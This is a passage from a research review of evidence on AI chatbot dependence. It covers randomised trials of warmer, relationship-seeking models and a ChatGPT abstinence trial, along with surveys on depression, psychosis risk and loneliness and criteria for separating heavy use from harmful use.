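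The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was, using five strengths from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's ordinary behaviour) to +1 (very warm, with claims of feelings and personal experience). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later.

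This design is better for finding causes than letting people choose how warm a chatbot to use. It is also more precise than telling a model to be friendly. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model barely changed, whereas models given only written instructions changed a great deal.

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, because ratings had fallen a little for the relationship-seeking models and slowly risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage.

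Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week people rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week, a feeling Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings were about six points higher with relationship-seeking models. They rose over the month in every group, but faster in the groups with warmer models. Meanwhile, people felt less and less that the AI understood them.

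Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model. The study measured this with a single question, which isn't enough to tell whether participants were really attached to the model or felt the mild sadness people feel at the end of anything pleasant. Mild sadness is a possible explanation because 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

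Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Enjoyment, sadness and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found a machine with an emotional life off-putting. This differs from most drugs, where a larger dose usually makes dependence more likely. But the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a strength of 0.28, so a company that made its models a little warmer to please users would move them towards the peak.

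Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, participants could either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. Rates were highest for the moderately warm model but also high for the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly overall. The evidence for attachment therefore comes mostly from the questionnaires.

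After a month, relationship-seeking models had made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate rules out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The models also made no significant difference to loneliness and social connection. People who had talked about their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues suggest that those who talked about their emotions missed out on a benefit rather than suffering direct harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-session studies.

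The results of the two large trials seem to conflict on how emotional or personal conversations affect dependence. In the British trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI by nearly nine points compared with political ones, while in the MIT trial, personal conversations were associated with less dependence than open-ended ones. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. Few people are eager to resume a debate about UK policy, but an open-ended conversation can be about whatever a person likes best. The British measure of reliance also included having acted on the AI's advice during the week, and people who discuss their own problems have more advice to act on.

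### One more person in 23, or in 11

Averages reveal little about individuals, so Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by the direction their own ratings moved. "Liking" was how likeable and engaging participants found the model, and "wanting" was separation distress.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Dependency | Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
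| Aligned disengagement | Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

After a month, 23.0% of ordinary adults showed "dependency", meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would show both by coincidence. Because the observed share is lower than that, the overall figure provides almost no evidence about whether chatbots create dependence.

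The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Relationship-seeking models raised the share of people with the dependency profile by about 4.3 percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding ones, or one additional person for every 23. Emotional conversations raised it by the same amount compared with political ones. Having both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations raised it by about 9.1 percentage points compared with having neither, or one additional person for every 11.

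We can also estimate the risks from the reported odds ratios. They are consistent with a rise from about 21% with cold models to about 25% with warm ones, and from about 18% to about 27% for the combination. Even among people who debated policy with a model built to avoid relationships, nearly one in five had the "dependency" profile, and it is hard to believe that they were becoming dependent on the model.

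The smaller effect is also uncertain. With about 800 people on each side, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight or nine points. The combined effect is more certain. But neither number measures how many people a chatbot would harm compared with no chatbot, because everyone in the comparison was using one.

The profile is far from a diagnosis. It depends only on whether each rating trended up or down, so someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 78 would qualify. Participants did not need to have lost control, tried to cut down or suffered any damage to work, sleep or relationships. They could hardly have shown a loss of control within the study, because the researchers decided when and for how long they talked to the AI. The randomised comparison does show that relationship-seeking makes this pattern of ratings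 somewhat more common. The pattern resembles an early stage in one theory of addiction, but whether it leads any further is unknown.

### Taking the chatbot away

Another way to test for dependence is to see what happens when people stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages that broke the ban.

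Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the group that abstained from AI for two weeks, and the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. Those who abstained also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The group that abstained did not spend significantly more or less time working.

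This trial supplies a comparison that the MIT trial lacked. People here became less lonely when they stopped using ChatGPT, so the drop in loneliness during a month of use in the MIT trial may not mean that ChatGPT helps. The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a point of seeing friends. The result is still reasonable evidence that ordinary practical use can displace a little human contact. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show compulsion, because people can lose some contact with others through using a chatbot and still have no trouble stopping.

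The null results are more relevant to dependence. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being, although mood should have suffered if regular users went through something like withdrawal. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the rule throughout. At the follow-up, problematic use did not differ significantly between the two groups, and scores had fallen in both. Those who had abstained said they were using AI less than before, but among the people who shared their usage records, the difference between the groups was not significant.

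After people stopped using AI, loneliness fell no more in those who had used it for longer each day, although it fell more in those who had older accounts. This is a reason to be careful with the MIT finding about heavy users. If long hours made people lonely, one would expect the heaviest users to gain most from a break.

These otherwise reassuring results have one large gap, because only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. That left out anyone who could not face two weeks without ChatGPT. People who had repeatedly tried and failed to stop might well have turned the offer down, or might have been desperate enough to accept it. More people dropped out of the one-day group (about 26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group stood to earn much less. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis and got similar results.

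A smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), asked 11 people in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary, to record how this disrupted their work. The study can suggest questions for a larger trial, but it has too few participants to measure how often people suffer when they go without these tools.

### The price of a week without AI

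Economists sometimes measure how much people want a drug by offering them money instead. *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to AI with 420 university students in Bogotá. In a questionnaire, students chose between using AI tools for one, two or four weeks and receiving money for going without. The sums ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.41 to $24.12), payable either at once or after three months. The choices were hypothetical, so the study did not test actual abstinence.

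The crossover point is the sum at which a student switches from AI to the money. Average crossover points were between 1,595 and 3,476 pesos, well below the smallest offer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most students would have given up AI for less than the price of a coffee. Their scores on a scale of AI dependence were low on average and had no significant relationship with their answers.

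The figures are odd in two ways, however. The students seemed to want less money for giving up AI for four weeks than for one, which makes little sense if they valued it at all. The averages and spread also exactly match what they would be if every student's crossover point had been either zero or 10,000 pesos, as though the four larger offers had no effect. Both oddities would be explained if the analysis recorded 10,000 for students who accepted the smallest offer and zero for those who refused it. About 35% would then have accepted it for one week without AI and only 17% for four weeks, as one would expect. That would mean most students refused the smallest offer, and the result would mean nearly the opposite of what it appears to mean. The published figures alone cannot settle this, so the study is weak evidence either way until someone checks the data.

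Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because a high price for giving up a chatbot can reflect usefulness as easily as dependence. For example, a student with a thesis due on Friday might refuse $24 to go a week without ChatGPT because it saves her ten hours of work.

### What the trials leave untested

None of these researchers selected people for being susceptible, for instance because they had OCD or depression, or had already tried and failed to cut down. Some such people will have taken part by chance, but too few to affect the results. Suppose that one user in a hundred is prone to compulsive use. The MIT trial would then have included about ten of them, or roughly one in each of its nine groups. If all ten had become severely dependent and gained two points on the five-point scale, the average for the whole trial would have risen by only 0.02, so a null result for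 the average user doesn't rule out serious harm to a few.

The trials also lasted only about a month, while a diagnosis of gaming disorder normally requires a year of symptoms. In the two large trials, researchers paid people to use the chatbot every day or every weekday, usually for a few minutes. Such trials can show whether people grow fond of a chatbot, but they are much less suited to showing whether people would use it for hours longer than they intended. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models by now, and newer ones may be more or less habit-forming.

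*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that how dependent people felt on AI did not match some existing measures of dependence, particularly hours of use and dependence scales. A trial that uses these measures could therefore find a change in scores when users feel no more or less dependent, or miss a change that matters to them.

Researchers cannot ethically try to give vulnerable people a compulsion, but they could test whether changing the product helps those who already have one. They could recruit people who have repeatedly failed to cut down, and others who use chatbots as much but have no such trouble. Half of each group would use the ordinary chatbot, and the other half would use a version that is less warm or that suggests a stopping point. Over six months, clinicians who did not know which version each person was using could assess sleep, work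 and failed attempts to stop. If the altered version helped only the first group, that would be good evidence that the original had been sustaining compulsive use in susceptible people.

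## Which people are more susceptible?

Researchers would need to recognise susceptible people in advance to run a trial like that before anyone had come to harm. A person is susceptible if a trait, condition or circumstance makes harm from the same use more likely. Few studies test this directly. Most ask whether people with a problem such as depression use chatbots more, or score higher on a dependence questionnaire. A depressed person could do both even if an hour of chatting were no more likely to harm them than anyone else.

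### Depression and anxiety

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the Chinese estimates of AI dependence, 17.14% and later 24.19%. It is also the best evidence on whether distress comes before dependence. The researchers gave paper questionnaires to 5,057 school pupils in spring 2022 and surveyed 3,843 of them again that autumn. The pupils who stayed in the study were 13 years old on average.

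Pupils rated five statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and Huang and colleagues counted anyone who averaged above 2 as dependent. A pupil who disagreed with four statements and agreed with the fifth would count as dependent, with an average of 2.2, so both dependence percentages look too high. The share of pupils who reported losing control over their use, which rose from 15.73% to 19.91%, is a closer measure of compulsive use.

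To find out which came first, the researchers used a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts pupils' dependence in autumn from their depression in spring, holding their spring dependence constant, and then predicts autumn depression from spring dependence in the same way. Pupils who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring were about 0.10 standard deviations more dependent in autumn than their earlier dependence would predict. For anxiety the figure was 0.08. The effect of spring dependence on both later depression and later anxiety was 0.018, which could easily be chance. Because the study included so many pupils, the true effect in this direction over those months is unlikely to be much above 0.045.

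Huang and colleagues also tested four motives for using AI. Depressed pupils were more likely later to use it to escape their problems (0.072) and for company (0.050), and pupils with those motives in spring were more dependent in autumn (0.115 and 0.107). Multiplying the two figures for each motive gives the part of the link between depression and later dependence that runs through it, about 0.008 for escape and 0.005 for company. Using AI for entertainment or for tasks did not predict later dependence, and depressed pupils were slightly less inclined to do either. The results for anxiety were similar. Together, escape and company account for only about an eighth of the link between depression and dependence, so most of it is still unexplained.

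The study is also old for this subject, since its spring questionnaire came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The published definition of AI names ChatGPT as an example, but the spring questionnaire cannot have done so. The definition also included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri, so few of these pupils can have depended on anything like a modern general-purpose chatbot.

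*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) is a larger but weaker study that surveyed 20,847 adults once, in spring 2025. At least moderate depression was more common among people who used AI every day (32.0%) than among everyone else (25.9%). Personal use was significantly linked with depression, but use for work or school was not. People who used AI several times a day were no more depressed than those who used it once a day, which is a little surprising if AI use itself causes depression.

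In a survey of Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* reports slightly more depressive symptoms among those who used AI for writing or programming, as well as among those who used it for company. Overall, how often students used AI was unrelated to their symptoms. The link with writing may exist because students who struggle with their essays are unhappy and also need more help.

### Psychosis risk and other diagnoses

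Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions or hallucinations. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, through a website that pays people to take part in research. It classed 28% of the 952 people it analysed as being at elevated risk of psychosis, based on a questionnaire about early symptoms and how distressing they are. A high score means that a clinician is more likely to find a real risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

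People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it differently:

| Among the 846 people who had used AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Started six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Saw it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
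| Saw it as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it among the significant differences. The others are large for this field, but they still don't show that people at risk of psychosis are more prone to compulsive use, because Buck and Maheux did not ask whether anyone had tried to stop.

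The evidence on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is more limited. Nagata and colleagues describe one survey in which adolescents who had trouble with self-restraint, emotional control and planning were more likely to use AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. In interviews, people with ADHD said they often used it to start and organise tasks. The studies did not establish whether this was dependence or a sensible way to manage a disability.

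Nagata and colleagues devote no section to autism or past addiction, and studies of either are hard to find. Past addiction is a plausible sign of susceptibility, since theories of addiction suggest that some people are generally more prone to losing control. One of the Reddit users who described compulsive chatbot use had been addicted to pornography for years, but Vasiliu's patient with five virtual lovers had no history of addiction. OCD is better documented as a risk factor, and people who have it already have compulsions that a chatbot can feed.

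### Traits

People with an anxious attachment style worry that others will leave them and look for reassurance that they won't. Dagnino and colleagues found, mostly from one-off surveys, that this style is among the traits linked with emotional dependence on AI. Some researchers infer attachment problems without measuring them. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, and suggests that they may seek out something predictable that doesn't judge them. The study did not measure attachment style, so this explanation is a guess.

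The closest evidence on impulsivity concerns self-regulation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, surveyed 1,872 students and sorted them into four groups by their loss of control, compulsive use, avoidance of academic work, anxiety, sleep and distress. Students who were good at setting goals and managing their time were less likely to be in the group with the most problems, which contained 14.6% of the sample. This result is partly circular, because the measure of self-regulation also covered trying to solve a problem before asking AI, and a student who does that is almost by definition less dependent on it.

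It is unclear whether emotional avoidance, the habit of steering clear of unpleasant thoughts and feelings, makes people more likely to depend on chatbots. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026), the one study that followed students over time, measured AI dependence in 1,451 Chinese students in January, avoidance in March and anxiety in June. More avoidant students were much more anxious later. But students who had depended more on AI in January were slightly less avoidant in March, the opposite of what we would expect if people use chatbots to escape. Asking a chatbot for help with a dreaded essay may be a way of facing it. The study measured avoidance only once, after dependence, so it could not test whether avoidant people go on to become dependent.

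### Loneliness, loss and age

The evidence for loneliness is stronger than for any of these traits. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated reported more social use of chatbots four months later, and increased use also predicted more isolation afterwards. The survey measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. The researchers call their analysis exploratory.

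Loneliness may explain only a little about who turns to chatbots for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, but the association was weak (standardised coefficient −0.03).

The evidence on loss is mixed. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Yet Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, notes that major life events such as a breakup or a move did not predict more chatbot use in Folk and Dunn's survey. Both findings could be true, because the interviews included only people who used AI companions, while the survey averaged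 over everyone, including people who turned to friends after a breakup. Losing a job might also matter, since it takes away both company and routine, but studies of it are hard to find.

In theory, teenagers may be more susceptible because, as Nagata and colleagues point out, strong emotions and sensitivity to other people's opinions develop before full self-control does. Dagnino and colleagues also list younger age as a correlate of addictive AI use. But comparisons between age groups are inconsistent. Perlis and colleagues write in their summary that the link between daily use and depression was stronger in "younger users", yet it was significant only at ages 25 to 44 and 45 to 64, and strongest at 45 to 64. They had just 214 daily users aged 18 to 24, so they may have missed a link in that group. Their survey also had no participants under 18, and Huang's had no adults, so neither can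 show whether a 14-year-old is more susceptible than a 40-year-old.

### Does distress lead to heavy use, or the reverse?

If a 14-year-old girl is depressed and spends her evenings with a chatbot, a survey taken on one day would record the same answers whether the depression came first, the chatbot use came first, or something else caused both. She may have been depressed already and found that the chatbot took her mind off things. She may have started using it for fun, then become depressed because she stayed up too late and stopped seeing her friends. Or girls at school may be bullying her, which makes her miserable and leaves her with nobody else to talk to.

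Huang's results favour the first explanation but don't rule out the third. The researchers adjusted for gender, age and the family's social standing, but not for bullying. If bullying made pupils depressed within weeks and dependent on AI over several months, their depression in spring would predict their dependence in autumn without having caused it. The questionnaire may also have inflated the link, because one of its five items is about feeling anxious and upset without AI, and anxious people are more likely to agree with it.

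Most support for the second explanation comes from research on loneliness. This includes Folk and Dunn's single question and a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, described in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The experiment suggests that conversations with a chatbot can leave people lonelier. Consistent with this, the Americans who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Smartphone research also gives some reason to expect effects in both directions. *A systematic review of gender differences* describes a six-month study of 4,274 people in which depression and problematic smartphone use each predicted the other about equally (0.08 and 0.09). That study used much the same method as Huang's, so the method can detect an effect of use on mood when there is one.

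*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still heavily engaged saw other people less and had lower well-being. However, engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being at the end. The study measured later engagement, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may simply have been seeing their friends less and talking to the app more.

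Measuring dependence before distress does not solve the problem either. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) measured AI dependence in 865 students in November and distress the following May. More dependent students were more distressed in May (a coefficient of 0.284), but this does not show that dependence harmed them. The study did not measure distress in November, so they may have been just as distressed then. The researchers acknowledge that academic pressure could also have caused both dependence and distress. The same researchers' study of avoidance had a similar design and found no significant direct link between AI dependence and later anxiety.

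Distress probably comes before dependence more often than it follows from it, but loneliness and dependence may make each other worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible cycle in which people with few contacts turn to an AI companion and then see even less of other people.

The answer affects what would help. Treating the girl's depression makes most sense in the first case, limiting her use in the second, and stopping the bullies in the third. It also affects whether depression can serve as an early warning. In the first and third cases, a doctor could notice that she was depressed before she became dependent, but in the second, her depression would appear only after the chatbot had harmed her.

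### Why a group difference may not identify individuals

Suppose a risk group, such as people with depression, scores on average half a standard deviation higher than everyone else on a good measure of compulsive use. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. A cut-off exceeded by 5% of other people would be 1.645 standard deviations above their average and 1.145 above the risk group's average. About 13% of the risk group would score above that cut-off, and the other 87% would score below it.

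| Share of other people above the cut-off | Share of the risk group above it | Share of the risk group it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 97% |
| 5% | 13% | 87% |
| 10% | 22% | 78% |
| 20% | 37% | 63% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |

Lowering the cut-off enough to include 90% of the risk group would also include about 78% of everyone else. If we picked one person at random from the risk group and one from everyone else, the person from the risk group would have the higher score only about 64% of the time.

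A gap of half a standard deviation is a generous assumption. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people who used AI several times a day scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on psychosis risk than people who used it less, and this was one of the stronger results in the field. In that survey, 22.0% of the risk group and 9.9% of the others were intensive users, which almost exactly matches the third row of the table. So 78% of the risk group were not intensive users, and 60 of the 113 intensive users were at low risk. In Perlis's survey, daily AI users and other people differed in depression by only about 0.16 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a cut-off that identified 5% of one group would identify about 7% of the other.

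An average can also hide a very uneven effect. The risk group's average would still be half a standard deviation higher if one member in six scored three standard deviations higher and the rest scored the same as people outside the group. Those high scorers might need urgent help, but a clinician could not identify them from group membership alone.

### Susceptibility that comes and goes

Some of these markers change within weeks. Hailey, the young woman with generalised anxiety, relied on ChatGPT mainly in stressful periods. Her diagnosis stayed the same, so her therapist could not have used it to predict when she would rely on ChatGPT more.

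A survey every four months can easily miss a difficult period that lasts only three weeks. Suppose that 4% of people are going through a susceptible period at any one time and that each period lasts three months. If nobody has more than one, another 16% will enter a susceptible period during the year, so about 20% will have been susceptible at some point. A survey on 1 January would find only a fifth of them. Some of the people it found would be fine by April, although their records might still describe them as vulnerable.

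Other people are harmed without having any known risk marker. Buck and Maheux mention press reports of people with no history of mental illness who came to believe grandiose stories about their own knowledge or abilities after talking to chatbots. These cases involve delusion, not necessarily compulsive use, and a journalist can rarely rule out an earlier undiagnosed problem. Disorders are especially likely to be undiagnosed in young people. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that about 62.5% of mental disorders begin before age 25, with onset most common at 14.5. A teenager with a clean medical record may have a disorder that has only just begun, and heavy chatbot use could be one of the first things her parents notice.

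People can also be harmed without having any disorder, diagnosed or not. A programmer who stays up until four in the morning asking for one more version of an app may not be depressed or unusually lonely, and may have plenty of friends. Researchers have mostly looked for traits that identify people who go to a chatbot for comfort, so studies of loneliness and emotional support are of little help in understanding users like him.

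## Can moderate use be told apart from harmful use?

Traits and diagnoses are poor guides to who will be harmed, so a clinician or company might instead look at how a person uses a chatbot. They could consider how much time the person spends on it, what the person uses it for, whether the person can control that use, or whether it damages the rest of their life.

Three hypothetical people each spend about four hours a day with ChatGPT. A programmer uses it at the office to write and check code, and closes it when she goes home. A 74-year-old widower talks to it every evening about his late wife, his garden and the news, and feels better afterwards. An undergraduate opens it after dinner for her coursework and is still typing at five in the morning. She has hardly slept for weeks, misses most of her lectures, and has deleted the app three times this month. Most people would worry about the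 undergraduate but not the programmer, and would be unsure about the widower. A useful definition of harmful use must at least distinguish the undergraduate from the programmer.

### Time spent

A limit of three hours a day would catch all three of them, and a limit of five would catch none.

Time spent with a chatbot is also a weak predictor of problematic use among real users. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who used a companion chatbot at least once a week. Problematic use had a correlation of only 0.30 with session length and 0.34 with session frequency. If session length and problematic use both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 means that only about 22% of users in the top tenth for session length are also in the top tenth for problematic use, compared with 10% by chance.

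The researchers then used a program to sort the users into seven groups with similar answers. Problematic use was highest in two of them. "Lonely moderate users" (13.6% of the sample) spent an average amount of time with their chatbots, had little social contact and preferred chatbots to people. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18.3%) spent a lot of time with theirs but were less lonely than average, and they reported that the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. Ranking users by hours would make the fulfilled users the top concern, ahead of the lonely users, who seem to be worse off.

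The widower would probably count as a fulfilled dependent user. The questionnaire may classify a harmless attachment as a problem, or these users may have a problem that has not yet harmed them. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The seven groups are not distinct types either. Their silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other one, was −0.04. A score of 1 means clear separation, and 0 means people sit on the border between groups. The sample also contained few people like the three in the example, since 78% of users had sessions of half an hour or less and about 1% had sessions of more than four hours.

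Time spent is still some guide to whether use is harmful. *Towards classification criteria for internet gaming disorder* (Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer, 2015) found that addicted World of Warcraft players, 3.1% of its German sample, played more hours a week than players who were only highly engaged. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer had worse scores. In the survey of Chinese university students by Zhang and colleagues, 60.1% of the highest-risk group used AI daily or almost daily, compared with 8.7% of the lowest-risk group. But only 164 of the 456 daily users were in the highest-risk group, and 13 students in that group rarely used AI.

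Very long use is different because it inevitably takes time from other activities. The teenager who reported spending 89 hours on Character.AI in a week can't have had much time left for both school and sleep. Use of four hours a day is a reason to ask what that time replaces, which matters more than the number of hours.

### Purpose

Defining harmful use by its purpose would exclude the programmer, who uses ChatGPT only for work. Some evidence supports this approach. Among Chinese school pupils, using AI for escape or company predicted later dependence, while using it for tasks did not. The LLM-D12 questionnaire also scores dependence on AI for tasks separately from dependence on a relationship with it.

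Vasiliu describes the central difficulty as distinguishing "adaptive instrumental use from compulsive, emotionally driven behavior". This wording implies that practical use is healthy and emotional use is compulsive, which isn't always true. The widower's use is entirely emotional and seems to do him good. Someone who asks for new versions of an app until four every morning, and can't stop, is using the chatbot only for work.

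People's reasons for using a chatbot also change. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons people gave for starting to use a companion chatbot but 21% of their reasons for continuing. Companionship fell slightly, from 12% to 10%, so there was no general shift towards seeking companionship, even on apps sold for that purpose. But the largest group, "well-adjusted moderate users", mostly started out of curiosity and continued for emotional support, while the lightest users started out of curiosity and continued because the chatbot was useful. All these figures are approximate because people were recalling their original motives months later.

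Nobody seems to have measured how often people start using a general-purpose chatbot for work and end up using it for companionship. An undergraduate, for example, might ask for help with a statistics problem at nine in the evening. At eleven she mentions that she is going to fail the course, and the chatbot responds kindly. By one she is describing the breakup that put her behind, and at three she returns to the statistics because she feels guilty about not working. The chatbot's provider could label each message as work or companionship, but neither label would fit the whole night. The messages at three would count as work, even though she should have been asleep for hours.

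Knowing why someone uses a chatbot is more useful for deciding which harm to look for. A doctor might ask whether the widower still sees his friends, and an employer might ask whether the programmer can still find a bug by herself.

### Loss of control

Research on gaming has dealt with a similar problem by separating engagement from addiction. Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, found this division among 442 players of the online role-playing game Asheron's Call. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. They called the criteria for addiction "core" and the criteria for high engagement "peripheral", and did not regard high engagement as an illness. Their scheme splits salience in two, separating thinking about a game a great deal from letting it take over one's life.

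Some of the criteria carry over to chatbots better than others:

| Criterion | Meaning | Does it carry over to chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive salience (peripheral) | Thinking about the activity more and more | No: the programmer thinks about ChatGPT because it is part of her job |
| Tolerance (peripheral) | Spending more and more time on it | No: people use a tool more as they learn what it can do |
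| Euphoria (peripheral) | Getting a buzz or a high from it | No: finishing a piece of work is exciting too |
| Behavioural salience (core) | The need to do it dominates a person's life | Yes, but only for time that work or study does not require |
| Withdrawal (core) | Unpleasant feelings or physical effects after stopping | Partly: anyone who loses a tool just before a deadline will be upset |
| Conflict (core) | Trouble with other people, or within oneself, over the activity | Yes, although relatives may simply disapprove of talking to a machine |
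| Relapse (core) | Going back to it just as intensely after trying to abstain | Yes, unless a job or course obliged the person to go back |

A later study supports the division. Charlton and Danforth (2010), in *Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement*, questioned 388 players of the same game about their personalities. Traits such as emotional instability explained about 20% of the differences in addiction scores but only about 2% of the differences in engagement scores. This suggests that engagement is not just a milder form of addiction, since the same traits would then be expected to predict both. Because the players described themselves in a single survey, the study cannot show whether emotional instability leads to addiction or results from it.

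In the 2007 study, players tended to meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones, and Charlton and Danforth accept that some highly engaged players may be on the way to addiction. They suggest following such players over time.

The undergraduate meets the core criteria fairly clearly. She argues with herself every night, has deleted the app and gone back to it three times, and has let it displace everything else. The programmer meets none of the criteria. The widower has never tried to cut down, so his lack of failed attempts is weak evidence of control. A better sign of control is that he forgets about ChatGPT when his grandson comes to stay.

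Failed attempts to cut down are probably too common to show by themselves that use is harmful. According to Vasiliu, in the Zimbabwean survey that put addictive patterns at 32.7%, 65.8% reported having tried and failed to use AI less. If that figure covers all the students, about half of those who had failed to cut down did not count as addicted, even under the survey's broad definition. Many people also break resolutions about email and biscuits. The doctoral student who keeps working past ten has broken her resolution too, but her thesis is still on schedule.

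### Functional impairment

If use is harmful when it damages the rest of a person's life, then the undergraduate's use is harmful, since she is losing her sleep and her degree, but the programmer's is not. Most people would want both conclusions. This criterion also explains why four hours can be harmless for one person and not for another. Charlton and Danforth make the same point about games, where two people can play the same amount but only the one who suffers for it and finds it hard to stop is addicted.

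But impairment depends partly on luck. If the undergraduate's lectures started at two in the afternoon, she could keep the same hours and miss far fewer of them. Impairment can also appear late. The programmer may be slowly losing the ability to write code unaided, and she won't find out until she changes jobs or the service fails.

The cause is often uncertain too. Vasiliu describes a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam in which compulsive use was linked with disturbed sleep, partly through anxiety and burnout. The undergraduate may be awake because of the chatbot, or she may be talking to the chatbot because anxiety keeps her awake. Someone could test this by removing the app for a week to see whether she sleeps, but the result would prove little if she was anxious that week.

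The widower is the hardest case because whether his use is harmful depends on what his life would be like without the chatbot. He is doing better than last winter, when he spoke to nobody, but he might be doing worse than if he had joined a bereavement group. Neither he nor his doctor can know which comparison is fair.

Impairment works best as a criterion for harmful use when combined with loss of control. Someone who chooses to lose sleep for a month to finish a project is somewhat impaired but still in control, while the doctoral student has lost some control without much harm. The undergraduate has both problems. Requiring both would miss people in the early stages, which is a real drawback, but it would avoid treating most heavy users as patients.

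### Different kinds of user, or different degrees?

A line between moderate and harmful use would be easier to defend if harmful users formed a distinct group. Zhang and colleagues looked for such groups with latent profile analysis, which assumes that a population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical scores. A program searches for the groups that would make the observed answers most likely, then estimates each person's chance of belonging to each group. Researchers run it with one group, two groups and so on, and compare the results.

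The researchers used six measures, three of AI use and three of mental health, and settled on four groups:

| Average score | Low-risk (39.9%) | Anxiety-prone (25.7%) | Sleep-disrupted (19.8%) | High-risk (14.6%) |
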